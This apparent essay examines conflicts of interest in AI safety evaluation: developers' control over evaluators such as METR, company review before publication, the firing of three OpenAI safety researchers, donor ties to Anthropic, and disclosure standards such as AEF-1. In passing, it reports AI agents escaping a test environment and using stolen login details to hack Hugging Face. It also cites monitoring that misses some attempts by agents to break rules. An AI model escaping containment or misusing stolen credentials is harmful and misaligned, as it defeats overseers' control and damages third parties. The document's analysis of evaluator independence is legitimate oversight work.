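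Still, that is a fairly easy test of a developer's tolerance. A developer wants to know about flaws it can fix, and inviting someone to look for them makes it seem responsible. It would be much harder to welcome a finding that it should not release a model it had spent heavily on. It is unclear whether an evaluator would keep its access after reporting such a finding.

Social media researchers have more experience of losing access. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that platforms gave academics extensive data in the mid-2010s, then restricted access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook users' data. X later told some researchers to delete all the data they had gathered or pay $42,000 a month.

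Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for their data. They had already produced several papers when it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the users with a known political preference. There is no sign that Facebook left them out on purpose. But outsiders had nothing to check the data against, so an accidental omission could do as much damage as a deliberate one.

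Meta, Facebook's parent company, then worked with academics on a set of studies of the 2020 US election, including the one that estimated lost votes for Donald Trump. The two academics who led the outside team already had ties to Meta, and they could recruit only people who had dealt with the company through Social Science One. Meta had to approve every experimental design. The independent observer who oversaw the project called this arrangement "independence by permission".

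Around the election, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content without telling the public. The measures reduced that content while the researchers were studying its effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. The journals' editors and reviewers did not know about the measures when they assessed the work.

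"Independence by permission" also describes METR's position fairly well, although METR has more control over its methods than Meta's academic partners had. The companies' control over METR is clearest when METR wants to publish.

### Company review before publication

Outsiders who see confidential material often have to show the developer a draft before they publish. Developers have good reason to ask for this, because a report on an unreleased model could easily reveal a trade secret or a weakness that attackers could use. But a conclusion about risk may depend on the facts the developer wants to protect. Suppose an evaluator learns from internal logs that a developer's monitoring misses one in five attempts by AI agents to break the rules. If the developer can remove anything that comes from the logs, the evaluator can't publish the figure or explain why it is worried.

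METR left some material out of its August 2025 report on GPT-5. Sato, a METR staff member, said the omissions were details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report to OpenAI, and that none of them affected METR's conclusions. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had "required review and approval" of the text.

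METR (2026) gave the same notice in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol and defended the arrangement, calling it "very reasonable" for developers to check that a report doesn't accidentally reveal secrets. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, not approving conclusions about safety. METR did not change any conclusions or soften its tone because of the review, and it could freely publish anything that depended only on public information. But it told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned them for that reason not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

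An informal understanding is probably good enough when the findings are mild, but it offers the least protection when they are bad, because that is when a company's lawyers are most likely to check what the contract allows. The involvement of communications staff is also a little worrying, since their job is to protect the company's reputation rather than its trade secrets, though they may only have wanted to coordinate the report with the model's launch. Still, METR's terms improved a lot in three years. In 2023 it had no right to tell the public its findings. By 2026 it was publishing them and warning readers about OpenAI's veto in the same document.

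Scientists who work for technology companies usually have less freedom. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, they generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need the company's approval to publish. In 2025 four Meta employees alleged that the company had hidden research on risks to children, and gave the US Congress internal documents to support this. They said that Meta had deleted and edited evidence of harm, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, such as data on children's use of its virtual reality headsets. The research concerned Meta's apps and headsets, not its AI models, but the alleged methods would work equally well on AI research.

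Meta answered that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Companies do have to handle children's data carefully, so this could explain some of what happened. It is a less convincing reason for not finding out whether children were in danger, because researchers can often do this without keeping names. The allegation about the lawyers is the most troubling part if true, because no paper can be written or leaked if nobody collected the data.

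A company can also publish accurate research selectively. In 2023 Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts at once. Facebook has presumably tried many other remedies, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no Facebook paper about one that failed or made things worse. Readers therefore can't tell whether the bans were Facebook's first attempt or the first that seemed to work.

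Registering studies in advance, as drug researchers now do, is less of a safeguard when a company owns the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the company could analyse its data privately, see that the results suit it, and only then invite academics to register a study. Even if the academics followed the rules and the journal promised to publish whatever they found, the company would already know the result.

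External alignment researchers who work on open models avoid nearly all of these restrictions. The restrictions mainly affect research on unreleased models and companies' internal records, where a serious failure might well show up first.

### The hope of a job

Developers can also influence researchers through the jobs they might offer. For example, a fellow at a developer might have two ideas for a project. The first would improve a monitoring method that the company already uses, and the second would check whether the company's latest safety report left anything out. The fellow's mentor works for the company, and more than a third of earlier fellows at Anthropic got jobs there, so a job is a realistic hope. Even if nobody discourages the second project, the fellow might choose the first because they suspect the company would prefer it. The prospect of a job can therefore steer researchers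 toward work the company likes, even though an investigator would find no evidence of pressure.

Fellows who believe that a developer dislikes critical projects will avoid such projects, whether or not the belief is true. A developer that welcomes criticism would therefore benefit from showing that it hires people who have published awkward findings about it.

The same hiring figures also fit a more favourable explanation. Alignment research is a young field with few experienced people, and fellowships train more of them. Because developers do so much of the research, many fellows will end up working for one, much as many junior doctors stay at the hospital that trained them. If former fellows make a company's models safer, the programme has achieved its purpose, and they may achieve more as employees than as outside critics.

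Hiring rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict that many fellows will get offers. A better test would have independent researchers rate fellows' papers for quality and for how awkward they were for the developer, without knowing who received an offer. If awkward papers led to offers as often as other papers of equal quality, that would be good evidence for the training explanation. This test would miss fellows who avoided awkward subjects from the start, so the researchers would also need to ask fellows, in confidence, which projects they had considered and why they dropped them.

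Jobs and personal relationships also connect developers to evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One employee had recently left Anthropic to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

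Companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating frontier models. They are right about the expertise. But if every qualified evaluator has worked for a developer, lives with someone who does, or may apply to one next year, conflicts of interest are harder to avoid but no less important.

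### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

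ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' accounts. Korbak said the company had blamed how he communicated with METR but had given no details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep its AI monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

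OpenAI disputed this. It said, without giving further details, that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and the two accounts may be partly compatible. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help a safety investigation, and a company can sincerely object to the breach. The messages to METR and the exact wording of the policies would help settle the dispute, as would records of how OpenAI has treated employees who shared similar information for other reasons, such as helping a business partner. If those employees received only a warning, the researchers' account would be much stronger.

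Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the dismissals could make outside evaluation harder. The three researchers feared that what OpenAI had said about their departure, inside and outside the company, had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who hear that a colleague lost his job over how he spoke to an evaluator, and don't know exactly what he did wrong, have good reason to tell evaluators less. That would hurt even an evaluator with a contractual right to any document it requests, because it often needs a candid employee to tell it which documents exist.

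OpenAI does not seem to have turned against METR itself. Less than two weeks after the company announced the dismissals, METR published the results of its test of OpenAI's monitoring system.

### What donors can pay for and what needs a law

Philanthropists can remove some of this dependence. They can pay for the computing that evaluators now get free, at least on released models. They can also fund longer posts, which makes a developer's job offer matter less. A researcher with five years' salary from a foundation has less reason to worry about a developer's opinion than one whose fellowship ends in four months. Their money also gives evaluators some bargaining power. METR, for example, can afford to turn down a contract with a bad publication clause. A developer that wants a respected evaluator's name on its safety claims would then have to offer better terms or do without.

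More donations won't persuade a developer to allow outside review if it chooses to do without it. Common Dreams quotes two experts who wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. Henry Papadatos, who runs the evaluation group SaferAI, similarly told Curi that the companies' openness was good but needed a firmer basis than their goodwill.

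Some US lawmakers want to make outside checks compulsory. In July 2026 a bipartisan group of six House members proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce (Reuters, 2026). The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that would license private organisations to verify developers' safety. These organisations would report to the government at least twice a year, and if they found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. In Europe, the Digital Services Act lays the groundwork for compulsory access to social media companies' data, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues think it is too early to judge how well it works.

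A right of access would achieve little if the developer could still block the report, so the law would also have to protect publication. Perhaps it could let a developer remove trade secrets but not conclusions, and give someone else the final say when the two overlap. For sensitive data, Bak-Coleman and colleagues usefully suggest a "clean room", a secure place where researchers can analyse data but not take it away. Independent boards, not the companies, would decide who gets in. Researchers who collect public data without a company's help may also need legal protection. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after the group used such data to report a rise in hate speech on the platform.

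Employees need a different kind of protection. In 2024, current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. In its reply, OpenAI mentioned its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline can help an employee whose manager ignores a warning, but it is much less help to someone like Korbak, whose dispute was with the company itself over what he had said to outsiders.

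Whistleblower laws may not protect an employee who tells a nonprofit evaluator about something dangerous but legal, because they often cover only reports of illegal acts to the authorities. Lawmakers could extend protection to employees who give safety information in good faith to an evaluator their company has invited in. They would still need to let companies punish careless leaks, or developers would have a good excuse to stop inviting evaluators.

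## Whether philanthropic donors are free of the same interests

METR refuses money from AI companies, but some of its donors have links to people and firms that invested in those companies. The donors METR thanks include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn backs, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic in 2021. Jane Street was a significant investor in another Anthropic round in May 2026, according to GIC (2026), the Singaporean state fund that helped lead it. Philanthropic money may still have come from a developer's success, though these donors may well want METR to be as tough as possible on Anthropic.

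### How developers' wealth reaches safety nonprofits

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving recommends roughly 30 to 40% of all tracked AI safety funding. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the couple have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient.

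Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in the same 2021 round as Tallinn. Forbes reported in late 2025 that he and Tuna had moved this stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle early that year. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reports the same transfer, though both accounts may rest on what the couple told journalists. Neither the couple nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI, although they gave its nonprofit arm $30 million in 2017.

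The $500 million estimate is probably far too low by now. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. By June, they valued it at $965 billion, according to Gamboa (2026) in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*. If the vehicle has kept its shares, they could be worth well over $1 billion.

After the transfer, Moskovitz and Tuna should no longer get richer when Anthropic does well, but their philanthropy still has more to spend. By Bero and Grundy's rules of thumb this is still a conflict of interest, because the vehicle could sell the shares and because owning them always gives a reason to favour the same company. The conflict is milder than before, since nobody can spend the gains on themselves. The stake is also a small part of the couple's wealth, which Forbes puts at about $21 billion including their foundation. Most of that wealth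 originally came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also builds AI models. If they have kept much of it in Meta shares, their largest financial tie to a developer may be to Meta.

Tallinn is closer to a typical investor. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he is a board observer at Anthropic and the main funder of SaferAI, which rates companies on their safety practices. An investor like Tallinn could defend owning AI shares as insurance. If AI advances quickly, safety research becomes more urgent, and the shares pay for more of it. A company like Anthropic would also have found other investors, who might have kept the profits. This is a reasonable case for buying the shares, but it doesn't make the owner a neutral judge of the company.

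Developers' employees may soon give much more than the early investors have. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledges were worth about $37.8 billion at the February valuation and would be worth more than twice that at the June valuation. Much of this money may go to malaria nets or politics, and the pledges may not be binding. But even 1% of it would be several times the $71 million METR raised in its recent campaign.

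Anthropic's safety policy recommends that independent bodies review developers' safety claims, and requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has noted that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. The income of a nonprofit that expects such donations could rise and fall with Anthropic's share price, even though the nonprofit owns no shares. This probably should count as a financial interest under the policy, but it is unclear whether it does.

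The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest, because it holds a large stake in OpenAI and also oversees it. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes the foundation and Coefficient as the two likely main vehicles for the wealth that planned stock market listings by OpenAI and Anthropic would release. One estimate puts that wealth at $370 billion. The evaluator Transluce treats the foundation as part of the developer because largely the same people govern both. That seems right, since a director of both is responsible for the company that a grantee might criticise, whereas Good Ventures can criticise Anthropic without having to run it.

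Personal ties are the hardest to assess. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient's grants. Coefficient's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its team have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants, and argues that these ties can provide useful information as well as create conflicts. Both are plausible, because a grantmaker who socialises with alignment researchers learns which of them do good work but also finds it awkward to turn them down.

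Some of these ties may favour one AI company over another. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient's main donors invested in Anthropic but have no stake in OpenAI, although they once gave money to its nonprofit arm. If their financial interest affected Redwood at all, it would more likely make Redwood too hard on OpenAI than too easy. As with the statin makers, the direction of any bias depends on whose product is being examined, so a critic who counts ties to "the AI industry" as a whole could miss it.

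### Whether to accept employees' gifts

Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator like METR, has made the opposite choice and accepts money from developers' employees. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* gives the shares of its 2025 revenue that came from them.

| Source of money or help | Transluce | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Developers themselves | Allowed, but none in 2025 | Refused |
| Employees of OpenAI | 6% of 2025 revenue | Refused |
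| Employees of Anthropic | 32% of 2025 revenue | Refused |
| Free computing or use of models | Allowed | Accepted |

All the employees' gifts to Transluce were unrestricted, and Transluce refuses any funding that would let a donor control its findings or rule out a line of research. The gifts let it do more work than it could otherwise have afforded. They also came from people who understand the technology and may be unusually good at spotting a useful evaluator.

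The donations make Transluce less credible, especially when it compares the two companies. Anthropic's employees gave 32% of its revenue, more than five times the 6% that OpenAI's employees gave. If Transluce reported that an Anthropic model was safer than an OpenAI one, a sceptical reader would have reason to wonder whether the donations had influenced the finding, even if it were correct. Transluce would also find the Anthropic employees' donations much harder to replace. It doesn't state how many of them gave. Fifty small donors would be unlikely to all stop giving at once over a bad report about their employer, but one or two large donors might.

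METR avoids this problem by refusing gifts made "by or at the direction of" frontier companies' employees, which includes gifts an employee makes through someone else. The rule seems to have become stricter in 2026. In March, METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and the people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it was usually stricter in practice, and it had already turned down some donations to protect its impartiality.

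A group that follows this rule gives up whatever the employees would have donated. METR can evidently afford to, having raised $71 million without them, but it is probably the best-known evaluator in the field. A new group with three staff and no reputation might have to choose between accepting an Anthropic engineer's donation and closing down.

METR's rule also has the odd result that it would refuse $500 from a junior engineer at Google but can accept millions on the recommendation of a fund backed by an early investor in Anthropic. METR could fairly answer that it negotiates with a company's staff, not its shareholders, so gifts from staff are more likely to interfere with those negotiations. But the investor may have much more to lose from a damaging report than the engineer.

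Donations from former employees are a bigger gap. Transluce counts a gift as coming from a developer's employee only if the donor worked there at the time, and METR's wording also refers to employees. Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in early 2026. If someone left the company with $20 million in shares and donated to Transluce the next day, the gift would not count toward Transluce's 38%, even though the donor's financial interest in Anthropic would be unchanged.

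Other groups have looser rules or none. In March 2026 Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepted money from large developers, according to Transformer. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policies on gifts from developers' employees.

### Whether a charity in between removes the influence

Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the studies of social media research, argues that a charity standing between a company and an evaluator does not make the evaluator independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) responds to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The forum wants developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and those evaluators to be "meaningfully independent".

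Bak-Coleman mapped the links between these organisations, the AI companies and the charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. He found that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities set up or support the evaluators, and that staff move between all three. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley has advised OpenAI and worked for Longview Philanthropy, a charity that advises donors, and for a research centre and a forecasting institute that had effective altruist funding.

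Bak-Coleman then applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy to the whole network. The test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less if METR published its staff's conflicts in full. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, the charity was called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". Most people would probably trust Cleaner Futures less, whatever its staff were like. He expects some people to reply that the billionaires have given their shares to charity or that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that he is concerned about the structure and how legitimate it looks to the public, as well as any actual influence.

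The oil analogy is persuasive about public trust but obscures a difference in actual influence. The name "Carboniferous Giving" suggests a charity that oil companies fund and direct, whereas Coefficient's main donors hold a minority stake in one developer and don't run it. An oil company that disliked a report could tell its own charity to stop the funding, but Anthropic has no such power over Good Ventures. A charity with its own endowment therefore removes one of the most dangerous ways a company can punish a finding. But the donors' wealth still depends partly on the company, and the grantmakers may still be married to its executives.

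Bak-Coleman's map is also better at showing that links exist than at showing how strong they are. He says it is not exhaustive and that he used AI extensively to build it. Any small technical field would look tangled on such a map, even one with no improper influence. His claim about trust would be easy to test. Researchers could show people the same evaluation of an AI model, vary the description of who funded it (the developer, a foundation that owns shares in the developer, a foundation that doesn't, or a government), and ask how much they trust it. If people trusted the evaluation about equally with either foundation as the funder, the public would care less about a foundation's shareholding than Bak-Coleman expects.

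Employees' donations can also go disproportionately to agreeable organisations without anyone planning it. People who think a company should stop building AI don't usually take a job there, so its employees tend to think careful development is possible, and they give to groups whose work fits that view. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* recounts a similar argument, in which groups whose conclusions would constrain the industry lose out on funding although nobody intends to harm them.

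Suppose two safety groups do equally good work. One tests models for developers, and the other campaigns for a halt. Donors outside the industry split $10 million evenly between them. Developers' employees give $40 million, nine-tenths of it to the first group. The testers get $41 million and the campaigners $9 million, a more than fourfold difference, though outside donors alone would have funded them equally. This is industrial selection by many small funders instead of one company, and it happens even though every employee gives sincerely and without needing to know what the others are doing.

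The pattern of funding fits this argument only in part. Transformer expects little money from sales of Anthropic's shares to reach groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's US branch, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, also expects little to reach groups that want less regulation, which would often suit developers. Anthropic's employees have given at least $401,250 to politicians who support AI safety rules. These employees might favour rules that hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, but a simpler explanation is that they believe in moderate regulation.

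Elmore's accusation would be more convincing if foundations with no stake in AI were more willing to fund her group than Coefficient is. If they turned it down just as often, the more likely reason would be that grantmakers doubt that protests work.

### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

The same worry applies at the United Nations. In February 2026 the UN named 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI that it presented as "fully independent", according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). They included Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a research scientist at Microsoft. The governments that created the panel could not agree on detailed principles to guide it, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the panel's founding document did not say how its rules of procedure would be settled. The UN's climate and biodiversity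 panels had left such rules, including policies on conflicts of interest, to a meeting of all their member states.

The panel named its funders in its preliminary report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tech Policy Press complained that the report gave no amounts, and wrote that "naming donors is not the same as managing their influence".

On September 25, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies the panel had assessed. According to Ahmed, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest.

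By the definition used in medicine, the UN has conceded that some people were in a compromising position, not that they wrote anything biased. To judge whether this matters, a reader would need to know which members had which ties and whether they worked on the passages about those companies. A tie to a donor is also weaker than a salary. The panel's most obvious conflicts are those of members employed by Google and Microsoft, and the UN announced those from the start.

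### Four replies

Defenders of philanthropic money point out that donors can't take back a gift. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, similarly told Transformer that if AI shares crashed, nobody would claw back gifts that employees had made from honestly earned shares. Nonprofits had to return grants from the charitable arm of the crypto exchange FTX after it collapsed in 2022, but that money came from fraud. Kaufman is probably right, and an evaluator with three years of funding in hand can publish what it likes during that time.

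After that it needs another gift. Redwood Research reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Redwood spent only $2.9 million in 2024, so the 2023 money could have covered about three years at that rate, and there is no sign that a donor was punishing it. But an organisation funded this way has to please a donor every few years, and it knows who its likely donors are. The reply is therefore convincing when a long grant has just begun, but not when the grant is about to end.

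A second reply is that many grantees criticise the companies their donors invested in. SaferAI, for example, cut Anthropic's safety score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, and later to the equivalent of 1.7, despite funding from Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. This is good evidence that Tallinn's grantees are allowed to criticise companies he invested in.

SaferAI's criticism of Anthropic is weaker evidence that money from Anthropic's investors has no effect on SaferAI's ratings, because SaferAI still ranks Anthropic first and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. Anthropic may simply deserve first place. Comparing SaferAI's ratings with those of groups that have no money from Anthropic's investors would help test this. If SaferAI puts Anthropic further ahead of OpenAI than the others do, using similar evidence, its funding would be a plausible reason. More examples of grantees criticising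 Anthropic can't settle the question, since a biased group could criticise every company and still be slightly more lenient towards one.

Investors can also reply that they believed in AI safety before they owned any AI shares. This is true of Moskovitz and Tuna. About a decade ago, years before Anthropic existed, they helped give $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the risks of AI. So their shares can't have caused their interest in AI safety, and it seems more likely that this interest led them to buy the shares.

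However, someone can sincerely believe for years that AI is dangerous and still judge a particular company too generously. Moskovitz's early giving doesn't show whether he would now fund a study concluding that Anthropic should shut down. Joel Morganroth had recommended the same test for heart drugs before the drug companies paid him, and their money still helped make it standard. If someone held a belief before receiving money, the money didn't buy that belief, but funders may still have chosen to support them because the belief suited the funders' interests.

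The most practical reply is that excluding this money would shut down much of the field. The evidence is mixed for gifts from developers' employees, since METR flourishes without them but Transluce would have lost 38% of its revenue. Excluding everyone who has invested in a developer would do far more damage. It would remove Coefficient's main donors, and with them perhaps a third of all funding. It would also remove Tallinn, whose Survival and Flourishing Fund has given about $150 million since 2019, and METR would lose some of its supporters.

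The reply is right about a total ban, but few critics need to ask for one. A mathematician who studies how to prove that a program is safe has little opportunity to favour Anthropic, unlike an organisation that ranks the company against its rivals. Excluding investors' money only from groups that rate or investigate particular companies would deal with the worst conflicts and leave most research funding unaffected.

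### Bias without profit

Even if Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn sold all their AI shares, they would still have opinions about which risks matter and which researchers are sensible, and billions of dollars to act on those opinions. Holman and Bruner's model does not require the funder to want a profit. If a philanthropist sincerely preferred the weak test in the earlier worked example and paid for more of it, the evidence would shift just as it did with the manufacturer's money.

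Moskovitz has been frank about using this power. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum about norms he disliked, he wrote that he couldn't control what the community chose, "but I can control whether I fuel it". In another comment, he said that many people at Open Philanthropy disagreed with him. Donors are entitled to stop funding things they dislike, and he didn't stand to profit from doing so. But a group that loses its money over its outlook is no better off than if a company had withdrawn the money over its findings.

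Developers make this complaint too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for journalists to spend several months in newsrooms, and one of these journalists wrote a story for NBC News that mentioned the Future of Life Institute, which helps to fund Tarbell. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the author, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, and NBC added a disclosure. OpenAI did not object to the reporting, and it had an obvious interest in discrediting the author, but it was right that readers should know about the funding. Like a company that wants to reassure the public about AI, a funder who wants the public to worry can influence which stories get written.

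In AI safety, several of the main funders have similar opinions as well as similar investments. Many came to the subject through effective altruism, as did many of their grantees and many of Anthropic's employees. Strauss and colleagues suspect that this philosophy is one reason researchers have neglected everyday harms such as addiction to chatbots. A donor who held no shares could have produced the same gap. The founder of Coordinal Research, a safety start-up that Coefficient declined to fund, described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". The rejection may have influenced this view, but applicants will feel they have to convince any funder that supplies a third of the money, however open-minded that funder is.

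Concentrated funding and financial interest are different problems, and solving one can leave the other in place. If one donor with no AI shares supplied 90% of a field's money, nobody would have a financial reason to protect a developer. But if that donor wrongly thought a risk was trivial, hardly anyone would study it. The field would need other donors who think differently. If the money came instead from a hundred equal donors who all owned shares in the same developer, no single donor could end a project, and a researcher turned down by one could ask the other 99. But all of them would lose money if the developer failed. Adding more shareholders wouldn't help. The existing donors would have to sell their shares, or people without shares would have to join them.

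The direction of a financial bias is also easier to predict. Anyone who knows what a donor owns can guess which findings the donor would not welcome and check for bias against them. A mistaken worldview is harder to detect, because a list of shareholdings doesn't reveal it and the people best qualified to notice it may share it.

Coefficient has acknowledged that it supplies too large a share of the field's money, and in 2025 it asked other funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Anthropic's newly rich employees are the most obvious candidates. Transformer points out that they can only correct Coefficient's blind spots if they don't leave their decisions to Coefficient. But Coefficient now invites outside donors to give through its funds, and Semafor calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives. If the employees give through those funds, the field will have many more donors,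 but the same few grantmakers will choose the projects, and more of their budget will depend on Anthropic's share price.

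## What disclosure and recusal can and cannot do

Finding enough new donors to change who pays for alignment research would take years. Meanwhile, researchers and evaluators have three easier safeguards. They can declare a tie (disclosure), stand aside from a judgement that the tie might affect (recusal), or refuse some kinds of money. Disclosure is by far the most popular. According to *The Limits of Transparency*, nearly all conflict-of-interest policies include it. It is easy to do, and nobody has to give up the tie.

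### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI systems. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR contributed to the standard. So evaluators largely wrote their own rules, as professions often do.

Three of its requirements concern conflicts of interest. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator (2.2). Evaluators must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it (2.3). They must also clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation (2.4), and a checklist specifies what to declare.

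*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the checklist is full of loopholes. One question on the checklist is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. The answer can truthfully be no even if a staff member left the developer last month or has a job offer from it. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. *PNAS*, for example, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before submission.

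Bak-Coleman gives real cases. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites the disclosure section of METR's own report for these talks, so METR told readers more than that question required. Another METR researcher contributed to a report evaluating OpenAI soon after leaving the company. The report's checklist doesn't show this, so readers would have to look up the researcher's career to find out.

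The rule on control also has a gap, because it covers only the developer under evaluation. A rival could control the evaluator without breaking requirement 2.2, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival held. This matters because a company can gain as much from a bad result for a competitor as from a good one for itself, as the statin trials showed. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. But US heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A member with ties to a competing drug's maker may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected.

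These gaps would be easy to close with one extra question about whether anyone on the team has worked for, advised or discussed a job with the developer or its competitors in the past four years.

The AI Evaluator Forum has since gone beyond disclosure for evaluators who work inside a developer. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations or have other significant commercial business with them, and that evaluators should refuse any payment that depends on their findings. These conditions would still allow a flat fee, and an evaluator paid that way may still want the developer to hire it again.

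### Who stands aside at METR and Transluce

At a minimum, Transluce bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating that developer's systems. An interest held through a spouse, partner or dependent counts too. Staff must report other potential conflicts, and Transluce may then take them off the evaluation or have their work checked more closely. Transluce itself holds no shares in developers.

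Transluce allows developers to pay for evaluations, although it had not done any paid ones by November 2026. It would disclose the payment and require the developer to do the same, even if the developer used the evaluation only to satisfy a regulator. With each result, Transluce also reports whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or the employees of either. This is especially useful because Transluce gets far more money from Anthropic's employees than from OpenAI's.

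METR takes no money from AI companies, so it doesn't do paid evaluations for developers. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and, in its reports on companies, to disclose any that remain. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, a rule that applies to METR staff when they work inside Anthropic.

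METR judges whether a conflict is serious by asking whether an outsider would trust the assessment less because of it, the same test that Bak-Coleman applied to the whole network of evaluators. Under its policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, METR must first write down the potential conflicts and what the staff who have them contributed.

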